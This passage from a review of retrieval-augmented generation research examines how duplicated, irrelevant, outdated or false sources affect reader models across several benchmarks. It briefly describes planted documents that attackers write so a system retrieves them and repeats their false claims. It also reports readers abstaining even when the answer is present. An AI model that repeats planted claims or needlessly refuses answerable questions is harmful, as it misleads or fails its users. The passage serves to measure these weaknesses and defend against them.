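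Retrieval raised accuracy in every collection. On finance and law, the reader correctly answered more questions than the retriever found complete evidence for, partly by combining incomplete evidence with knowledge from its training. It correctly answered 24.9% of the finance questions that it had failed without documents and for which the retrieved evidence was incomplete.

The averages also hide answers that the reader lost when retrieval was incomplete. If retrieval missed at least one fact for a question the reader had answered correctly without documents, the reader was right only about half the time in the specialised collections, and 9.6% of the time on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee attribute this to the reader abstaining too often. The Wikipedia figure applies to fewer than one case in five, because retrieval there was usually complete. Some of the loss may also come from lucky answers in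 the run without documents that the reader wouldn't repeat.

### Does repeating a claim sway the reader?

Copies that reach the reader might also make a claim look better supported. The experiments seem to conflict, but they test the reader on different tasks.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four small models questions about invented events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Each prompt had one to five documents, all of which supported the right answer. Accuracy was 0.5 to 3.3 points lower with five exact copies of one document than with a single copy. Paraphrases also made little difference. Five documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points.

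Ross and colleagues credit the variety of genres itself. There is a simpler explanation, which is that some genres are easier to read and a varied set always includes an easy one. An encyclopedia entry alone did almost as well as all five genres together:

| Reader | One document, average genre | Encyclopedia entry alone | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
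| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 82.4 | 80.1 |

The comparison is rough because the encyclopedia figures come from a somewhat different set of questions, but it suggests that most of the gain comes from one clear statement of the fact. In Brindle's case, a second copy of page 40 would add nothing, while a press release with the figure in its first sentence might help a weak reader.

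Repetition matters much more when sources conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. Most models preferred the government's version. When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it, even if both copies came from the same user. Repetition by one user shifted the models' source preference by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as agreement between two users (34 points). When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition only partly reduced the effect.

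Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect on contested yes/no questions. Four models first answered from memory and then saw documents that supported the opposite answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, and distinct documents did so in 63% to 68%. However, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change an answer, on average 1.3 to 1.5 compared with 1.7 to 2.2. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may also have been clearer than the original web text. Repetition had less influence when the prompt already contained evidence for both sides, at least for the largest model.

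Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined news, where copying is routine. Of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted, in percent:

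| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 |

Three copies of a report were enough for the two small models to accept its claim. The Gemini models showed no statistically significant increase in acceptance from one report to three, and Flash accepted almost any single report. Wording did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every false claim presented in three different phrasings, though different phrasing doesn't prove that reports are independent. The small models accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, and the reason is unclear. For phi4, neither the longer prompt nor the limit on answer length explains the drop.

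Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that the reports all came from one wire story cut its acceptance rate to zero, below its rate for a single unlabelled report. With this note, it also rejected true claims about invented people, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source.

These experiments suggest that repetition has little effect when a reader only has to extract an undisputed fact, but a large effect when sources disagree or the reader has to judge a claim. If five blogs copy the wrong figure of $421 million from one another, they could outweigh page 40, and a system that takes a vote across passages would have the same weakness. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the effect may be smaller in current ones. A tester can measure it by keeping page 40 in the prompt and adding one, three and then five copies of the blog post, padding the shorter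 prompts with unrelated pages to match the longest.

Removing copies before they reach the model helps if the copies are easy to detect. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave each model only one report from each group of near-copies, which cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of truths by at most about 4. Their detector, which compared runs of five words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased.

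## What wrong sources do to the model that writes the answer

After retrieval, the answer depends on how the reader handles documents that don't help. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and found that language models made many more mistakes. In 2024 Yoran and colleagues proposed that relevant documents should improve a reader's answers and irrelevant ones shouldn't make them worse. How closely readers meet this standard depends on whether the wrong source is unrelated to the question, resembles the right document, or states something false.

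### Random documents

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested how documents unrelated to the question affect a model's answers. It gave four small models 10,000 Google search questions, each with its gold passage from Wikipedia, and added either the highest-ranked passages without the answer or passages drawn at random from a collection of 21 million. The prompt told the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write NO-RES if no document contained it, and the software cut off every output at 15 tokens.

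These are the results for Llama-2-7B with the gold passage last, right before the question. Accuracy is in percent:

| Passages added | Hard negatives | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one random passage to the gold passage lowered accuracy, but adding fourteen raised it slightly above the gold-only score. MPT-7B improved more, from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. Falcon-7B never improved, and Llama 2's accuracy fell sharply when the gold passage came first, far from the question. Hard negatives lowered accuracy much more than random passages did. Those from a stronger retriever, itself trained on hard negatives, were even more harmful, and Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one of them.

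The best-known figure from Cuconasu and colleagues' paper, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from a different experiment, in which the answering model was given whatever the retriever returned. Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random passages added. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped about as much as random Wikipedia text. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

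Their tentative explanation involves attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the prompt. Earlier work had linked very low entropy to degenerate output, and adding random documents tripled the entropy. They said they couldn't settle the question.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found a simpler explanation. They reproduced the original results closely, then changed the set-up one piece at a time. Higher numerical precision made no difference, but the prompt and the output limit made a large one. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. But with the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank to fill in followed by a copy of the length limit, and those almost never contained the answer. The extra passages helped mostly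 by stopping the model from producing placeholder text.

The revised set-up put the prompt in the chat format that the models were trained on, allowed 100 tokens of output, and dropped both the five-token limit and the NO-RES option:

| Reader | Original, gold only | Original, 14 random added | Revised, gold only | Revised, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
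| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

In the revised set-up, random passages lowered every reader's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under a third prompt, which let the model say it was unsure, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from them, but none of the other four readers did better with 14 random passages than with none. So there's no good reason to pad a prompt with random text.

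The same flaw may have inflated the measured harm from hard negatives. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the large drop from one hard negative (56.5% to 42.8%) only under the original prompt, where refusals and cut-off answers were common. Amiraz and colleagues measured drops of 6 to 12 points with newer readers and deliberately hard distractors, and these are probably better estimates of the harm.

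### Look-alikes and long prompts: NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, introduces NoisyBench, the broadest test of this kind. It covers eleven datasets: three for question answering from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), three for reasoning, three for alignment (self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias) and two for tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four settings:

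1. Clean, with no distractors.
2. With random documents, 100 per question.
3. With random chat history, 20 unrelated conversations per question.
4. With a hard negative written for the task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for most tasks and checked that they did not change the question or give away the answer. The document question-answering tasks use the hard negatives from the original datasets. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, and random chats are the longest.

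The table gives the clean score and how much of it each model lost, in percent of that score:

| Model | Clean score | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0 | −19.6 | −38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3 | −17.9 | −34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1 | −23.8 | −30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | −15.2 | −16.1 | −40.5 |
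| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | −22.6 | −20.4 | −43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2 | −29.2 | −80.6 |

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the last row, an 8-billion-parameter model that was already the weakest without distractors. It also depends on the paper's use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero drags down. On one tool-use task, the 8B model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that task, its harmonic mean would fall by about 51%, and its arithmetic mean over all eleven tasks would fall by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the arithmetic mean falls by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

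The largest drop on a single task, in points, is DeepSeek-R1's fall from 93.0 to 33.7 on the social-bias test. The paper's text attributes this to random distractors, but the results table lists it under hard negatives. With random documents, the model scored 87.0. Random chat history did lower some alignment scores a lot. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4 to 53.7 on survival instinct.

For a question-answering system, only the three document datasets matter much. Here are ordinary averages over those three:

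| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 18.4 |

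Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed when it was given 100 random documents, but it fell 34 points with hard negatives. Nearly all of that loss came from MultihopRAG (84.0 to 33.0) and MuSiQue (87.3 to 37.4), whose questions need facts from several documents. On SealQA, the score fell 1.6 points.

Some of these numbers look odd. On MultihopRAG, the same hard negatives lowered the scores of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 by only 5 to 7 points and those of the other five models by 37 to 51. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 ran through the same outside service, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the gap. The paper also reports Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on MultihopRAG with hard negatives as 28.0 in one table and 61.0 in another. Either the tables cover different versions of the model or the results vary widely between runs.

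The scoring rule makes Gemini's drop even stranger. On nine of the eleven datasets, a model passes a question if any of its attempts, usually eight, is right. On the two tool-use datasets, every attempt has to succeed. With eight attempts, a model that is right half the time would score 99.6% under the first rule and 0.4% under the second. MultihopRAG uses the first rule, so a score of 33.0 means that all eight attempts failed on about two questions in three. This looks like a consistent failure rather than occasional distraction.

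### Longer reasoning

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that longer reasoning doesn't help. The team sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by embedding similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning came from the distractors' similarity to the question, not their length. The paper calls this an inverse scaling trend, meaning that more computation at answering time gives worse results.

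The evidence doesn't quite show that longer reasoning causes wrong answers. A confusing prompt could cause both, just as hard exam questions take longer and still lead to more mistakes. To test this, someone would have to run the same prompts with different limits on reasoning length.

In the same paper, agents that could call a retriever and a calculator beat the plain models on clean prompts but did worse than them on noisy ones, possibly because an early mistake carries over into later steps. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were hurt less by distractors, but nearly all of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the 14B and 32B models were almost identical.

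### What ordinary search results do

Testers chose or wrote NoisyBench's hard negatives to be difficult. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, instead used whatever a search returned. It drew 500 questions from each of three datasets and searched 20 million chunks of Wikipedia with BM25 and with an embedding model. Eleven language models then answered from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 chunks, given in the retriever's order, in reverse and shuffled. A model judge marked each answer right or wrong.

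They extended Yoran and colleagues' standard into three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No-degradation rate | The share of cases in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without any |
| Retrieval size robustness | The share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as with every smaller number of documents |
| Retrieval order robustness | 1 − 2σ, averaged over questions and sizes, where σ is the standard deviation of correctness across the three orders |

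Every reader scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most readers, average accuracy rose with the number of documents. Cao and colleagues conclude that people building these systems needn't worry much about how many documents to retrieve or how to order them.

High scores are easier to get than they sound. The no-degradation rate counts a question as a success even if the reader gets it wrong both with and without documents, so a reader that never answered anything correctly would score 100%. If a reader can answer half the questions correctly from memory and has a no-degradation rate of 90%, retrieval caused it to get one in five of those questions wrong.

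This also explains why larger models sometimes scored lower. Llama 3 8B was more robust than Llama 3 70B by these measures, mainly because the larger model gets more questions right without documents, so retrieval can make it lose more right answers. Mistral Large beat o3-mini when neither had documents, but it did worse with documents than without them. Retrieval made it lose the right answer in about 14% of cases, and Cao and colleagues estimate that avoiding such losses would raise accuracy by 12 points for both models.

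A high order score can also hide changes in whether answers are correct. If one of the three orders gives a different result from the other two, σ is 0.47 and the case scores 0.06. A reader with an order score of 90% therefore switched between right and wrong on roughly one case in ten, even if its average accuracy barely changed. Some of those switches would probably have happened with identical prompts.

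### False statements

A false statement does more damage than a passage that merely lacks the answer. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 7,468 single-step and 3,925 multi-step questions that mixes four kinds of wrong source. Its "distracting noise" is a gold passage with the key fact replaced, which makes it a misleading source. Its "inconsequential noise" is neighbouring paragraphs from the gold document's Wikipedia page, which are hard negatives. The other two kinds are low-quality text, some of it also false, and unrelated passages.

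Each prompt has ten passages, and the share of wrong ones goes from 0% to 100%. A model judge gives each answer up to five points, scaled here to 100:

| Reader | No documents | 0% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong | 100% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.3 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
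| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

Scores fell slowly until 50% of the passages were wrong, and quickly after that. When Zhang and colleagues used one kind of wrong passage at a time and left out the altered gold passages, scores fell sharply only at around 90%. The altered passages therefore caused most of the drop in the mixture. The paper's example of harm from a small share of wrong passages is unconvincing, though. It cites Llama-3.1-8B falling to 40.6% when one passage in ten was false, but that version used a filtering method and scored only 41.5% with no wrong passages.

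The MisleadQA experiments showed that even a true passage can mislead a reader when the gold passage is missing. Wang and colleagues also asked their readers directly whether a true passage about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question. The readers correctly classified only 62.4% of these passages as out of scope, although each passage stated its scope. Of the passages that a reader correctly rejected in this separate task, 20.3% still led it to the wrong answer when it was given the passage alone.

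Brindle's 2022 page might cause trouble in the same way. A model could, if asked, identify the page as being about 2022 and still answer $388 million because the prompt contains no other figure.

### Do stronger readers outgrow the problem?

One reading of this evidence is that wrong sources mostly hurt weak models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas and de Souza, 2025) tested 13 models on 300 news questions while raising the share of related passages without the answer from 0% to 80%. GPT-4o fell from 95.8% to 81.5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 95.3% to 80.4%, while Llama 3 8B fell from 93.3% to 60.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 88.4% to 45.6%. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) makes a related argument about training methods. Another reading is that even strong models fail when the hard negatives are well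 made, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on NoisyBench.

The tests differ in ways that explain most of the disagreement:

| Test | Wrong sources | Compared with | Result for a strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Ordinary search results | The reader with no documents | GPT-4o: worse in under 10% of cases |
| MUDDLE | Four whole look-alike documents | The source document alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash: −0.7 points |
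| Caldas and de Souza | Related passages, 80% of the prompt | Only passages with the answer | GPT-4o: −14.3 points |
| Magic Mushroom | Nine wrong passages in ten, some of them false | Ten gold passages | Llama 3.1 70B: −23.1 points |
| NoisyBench, document questions | Look-alikes from the original datasets | Clean prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro: −34.2 points |

The measured effect of wrong passages depends heavily on the baseline. In Magic Mushroom, Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.9 when half the passages are wrong, which is 37 points better than with no documents and 10 points worse than with ten gold passages. Cao and colleagues' method would correctly count this as a success for retrieval, and NoisyBench's would correctly count it as harm from distractors.

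The amount of good evidence also varies. In Cao and colleagues' tests, retrieving more chunks brought in more answers as well as more distractors. In the tests by Caldas and de Souza and in Magic Mushroom, every wrong passage replaced one that contained the answer. Part of the loss in those two studies comes from having less evidence, and it can't be separated from the loss caused by distraction.

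The kind of question matters too. A reader can answer a single-fact question from one passage, but a MuSiQue question requires it to find and connect several, and a hard negative at any step can make the answer wrong. Each MUDDLE question concerns a single document, which may be one reason its hard negatives had so little effect.

Large models score higher with wrong sources partly because they know more. When all ten passages in Magic Mushroom were wrong, Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.0, but the larger model could have scored 54.8 by ignoring the documents. Compared with answering without documents, both Llama models lost about half their score, Qwen2.5-72B lost two thirds, and Qwen2.5-7B lost a little over half. Caldas and de Souza ran no test without documents, so their results can't show how much of GPT-4o's resilience came from memory.

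Larger models do seem better at finding the gold passage among other passages, and when a question asks for a single fact and the other passages are true but irrelevant, the problem may have nearly disappeared. The evidence doesn't show the same for false passages, questions that need several documents, or prompts that lack the right document. It also lags behind current models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen their questions in October 2026, but the readers they tested were open models with at most 32 billion parameters and with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

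### Where the gold document sits

The accuracy of small, older readers depends heavily on where the gold passage appears in the prompt. With 18 hard negatives in the prompt, Llama 2 scored 37.8% when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it came first, and 18.0% when it was in the middle. That prompt nearly filled the model's 4,096-token window. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) used only five passages per question, and position mattered much less. Exact-match accuracy was 55.7% with the relevant passages last, 54.5% with them first, and 53.9% with them in the middle. Distractors had a far larger effect in that study. Adding one lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that needed two passages, and by about 14% on those that needed three or four.

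Newer readers differ in how passage order affects them. In Magic Mushroom, the position of the gold passage did not affect Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse when the passage was in the middle. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the retriever's order and that the other nine readers did better with the reverse, which puts the top result next to the question.

The effect was much larger in MisleadQA, where a false passage competed with the gold one. Readers gave the false passage's answer in 38.1% of cases when that passage came first and in 3.9% when the gold passage came first. MisleadQA's prompts put the question before the passages, so the first passage is the one nearest to the question. This result and the finding that later passages have more influence both fit a rule that the passage nearest to the question counts most, although MisleadQA's result could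 also reflect a preference for whatever comes first.

Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2025 that, with realistic retrieval, reordering passages to suit the answering model's position bias did no better than shuffling them at random. They explain that moving the top results to a favoured position promotes distracting passages along with relevant ones, so the effects largely cancel.

The case for putting the question last is clearer. In NoisyBench, models did worse when random chat history came after the question, because they tended to respond to the last message.

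### Refusing when the answer is there

A reader can also fail by abstaining when it has the gold document. In *The Powerless Noise*, Llama 2 got the chat format and the longer output limit but kept the original instruction, which included a NO-RES option and a five-token answer limit. With only the gold passage in the prompt, it scored 54.7%, and 51.7% of its wrong outputs, or about 23% of all outputs, contained NO-RES. Removing the option and the five-token limit from the instruction raised accuracy to 81.3%.

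Mazuryk and colleagues tested a softer instruction, which told readers to answer briefly and to say if they were unsure. With only the gold passage, accuracy was 3 to 11 points lower than when readers were told simply to extract the answer. Wang and colleagues' instruction to use only applicable context also lowered accuracy when the gold passage was present.

A reader that never abstains isn't the solution, because retrieval sometimes misses the gold document. The right balance depends on how much a wrong answer costs. In Magic Mushroom, Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused (2.4% of questions with ten gold passages, 5.9% with none), while Qwen2.5-7B refused often (13.8% and 45.2%). Treating the judge's scores as shares of correct answers, which is only approximate because the judge gave partial credit, the two compare like this:

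| Wrong passages in the prompt | Extra right answers from Llama | Extra wrong answers from Llama | Qwen is better if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 points | 0.0 points | Never |
| 50% | 11.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 right answers |
| 90% | 17.4 | 15.8 | 1.1 right answers |
| 100% | 10.6 | 28.7 | 0.4 right answers |

When a search tool's users check the source, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, and Llama would be the better reader unless retrieval failed completely. A wrong figure would hurt an analyst who copies Brindle's revenue into a report without checking far more than a refusal would, so Qwen would be the better reader for that analyst even when half the passages are good. Accuracy alone would rank Llama first in every row, so a test has to count wrong answers and refusals separately.

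## What these tests show about the open web

In the tests so far, someone chose the documents and usually knew which one contained the answer. A web search offers neither advantage. Suppose the analyst has no collection of annual reports and asks a tool that searches the live web for Brindle's 2023 revenue. The top ten results may include a page with the right figure, along with any of these:

| What the search returns | Example | Does a hard-negative test reproduce it? |
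|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | A company profile from early 2023 that gives $388 million | Yes, if the collection keeps old versions |
| Copied text | Five finance sites that reprint one press release | Only if the tester adds copies on purpose |
| Forum claim | A poster who is sure that revenue passed half a billion | Rarely, because most test collections contain no forum posts |
| Search spam | A page that repeats the question in its headings and gives no figure | Partly: the wording matches, but few test pages were built to rank high |
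| Machine-written article | A fluent company profile with an invented figure | Partly: testers often use machine-written passages, but they order them to be wrong |
| Sources that disagree | One filing gives $412 million, and a later one restates it as $409 million | Only if the test includes sources with different answers |

Outdated pages are the easiest kind of web noise to reproduce in a test, because any earlier version of a page can serve as a hard negative. StaleBench and MisleadQA both use such pages. Copied pages need a separate test condition, because a claim repeated across several pages can influence the reader model more than a single correct page does. Live pages also pass through a parser before they reach the model, and PixelRAG's experiments showed that a parser can drop the answer from the right page.

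How much spam reaches the reader depends on the search engine. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that modern search engines demote or block low-quality pages. Hard negatives taken from Google results therefore include only the spam that got past Google's filters. A company that crawls the web itself and searches it with an embedding model has no such filter unless it builds one, so a test based on Google results would understate its spam problem.

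The evidence is thinnest for machine-written articles. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, list inaccurate AI-generated content among the hazards of web retrieval, but their benchmark plants errors in ordinary web text. None of the benchmarks in this section records which pages a machine wrote, so they can't show how often such pages reach the top ten or how often they are wrong. Hard negatives written by a language model are a poor substitute, because the tester told the model to omit the answer or get it wrong, whereas a machine-written article on the live web may repeat the correct figure. Machine rewriting may also hide copying. The detector that Metales and colleagues used missed every article that a model had paraphrased, so a reworded press release could pass for an independent source.

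### Real search results that disagree

Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled how the sources for each question disagreed and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Each type of disagreement calls for a different response. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on and an ordinary prompt, gave the response that the researchers wanted:

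| Relation between the sources | Questions | Wanted response | Gemini's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer | 78.4 |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | An answer that combines them | 83.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate | 36.2 |
| Outdated information | 62 | The newest answer | 74.2, together with misinformation |
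| Misinformation | 5 | The true answer, ignoring the false source | 74.2, together with outdated information |

Misinformation turned up in only five questions. This count doesn't measure how common misinformation is on the web, because Cattan and colleagues took their questions from datasets known to provoke disagreement, mostly about changing facts and debatable topics. The annotators also compared sources with one another, so if all ten results repeated the same error, they would probably have labelled the question "no conflict".

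Under the ordinary prompt, six reader set-ups each included the right answer in 87% to 92% of their responses to the 228 questions that had only one. This measure is generous because it also counts responses that include a wrong figure. When sources were outdated, the readers often hedged. For example, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave 258 and "over 260" as competing counts, although a newer source gave 279.

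The opinion questions, which Gemini handled worst, have no gold document, so a test that compares a gold document with hard negatives can't represent them.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote questions that make a Google search return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Their Seal-Hard set has 254 of them. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Reader | No search | With search |
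|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

Search raised GPT-5's score by 26 points and halved DeepSeek-R1's. Part of the difference arises because the GPT models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the other two had Google results pasted into the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 lost most on facts that never change, where its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that change within a year, it rose from 6.2% to 7.8%. Search therefore did the most harm where the model already knew the answer. The size of the harm is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists DeepSeek-R1's accuracy as 19.3% without search and 15.4% with it.

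SealQA's scores don't measure how often a live search misleads a reader, because the annotators kept revising each question until several models failed it repeatedly. The questions are also hard for reasons other than bad sources. Given only the page that supports the answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% right. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and 50.4% when given five links, one to a page with the right answer and four to misleading pages.

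RAMDocs, a benchmark by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, is further from live search. Its 500 questions concern names that several people or things share, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the professor. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. The team made the false documents by replacing the right answer in retrieved web text with a wrong one. A response passes only if it contains every valid answer and no wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B passed 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. In a separate test with two valid answers, each backed by one document, adding up to three false documents cut Llama's score by 46%.

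These scores are low partly because a response that gives only one of two valid answers earns no credit. The order of the documents, however, helped the models slightly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a correct document came first for 476 of the 500 questions in the released files. Shuffling the documents lowered the accuracy of five models by an average of 1.4 points.

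The false documents in RAMDocs are planted, whereas those in CONFLICTS are natural noise, such as a stale profile, a careless post or a typo in a news story, which a search picks up when nobody is trying to deceive the system. A planted document is one that someone writes or alters so that a system will retrieve it and repeat its claim. Testers can estimate the rate of natural noise by sampling search results, but not the rate of planted documents, because their number depends on who would gain from deceiving the system and can jump as soon as someone tries. RAMDocs also doesn't test whether an attacker could get a page retrieved, since the testers put the false documents straight into the prompt. A real attacker would have to get the page retrieved but could keep revising it until it outranked page 40, which no fixed set of hard negatives reproduces. Search spam falls between the two kinds,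 because people write it to rank high, and any harm to a question-answering system is a side effect.

### Forum claims

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduces RAGuard, a fact-checking dataset that takes its evidence from Reddit discussions, a source of natural noise that most collections leave out. Each document is labeled supporting, misleading or unrelated, and a system has to judge a claim using the documents it retrieves. When those documents included potentially misleading posts, every system tested did worse than it did with no documents. Human annotators did better than the systems.

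This result is more severe than a drop from a clean prompt, which can still leave a reader better off than with no documents. But the collection consists of forum discussions, so systems had no fact-checks or official records to weigh against a misleading post. The result applies most directly to tools that search forums or social media, and less to web searches that also return better sources.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, a broader study, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Searching the web improved the models' verdicts, but only moderately, even though the fact-checks themselves were available online. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the research, cautions that most of the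 claims were older than the test and that the models could do worse on breaking news. PixelRAG's news test is consistent with that caution, since its reader model was less accurate with text search than with no search at all.

### Financial and policy reports

RARE-Set tests readers on official documents instead of web pages. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built it for *RARE* (Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation) from S&P 500 companies' annual filings, OECD economic surveys, and reports from recipients of US housing grants. Cho and Lee's RARE, the framework behind RedQA, is a separate project, and its acronym stands for something else.

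GPT-4.1 extracted linked facts from the documents, and the pipeline turned them into 48,322 questions, of which the experiments used 6,000. Most of the documents date from 2024 or 2025, which makes it less likely that a reader can answer from memory. Zeng, Cao and colleagues then changed one or both of these:

- The question, by adding typos, swapping words, rewriting the grammar or inserting irrelevant information.
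- The documents, by deleting the answer from the gold passage, by translating that passage into another language and back, or by using the top three results from each of three embedding models.

If a reader can answer a question with no documents, it has to stay right whatever it is shown. If it can't, it has to answer correctly when the documents contain the answer, and say that the answer isn't available when they don't. The scores are the share of cases in which a reader met this standard:

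| Reader | Changed questions | Changed gold passage | Real search results | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
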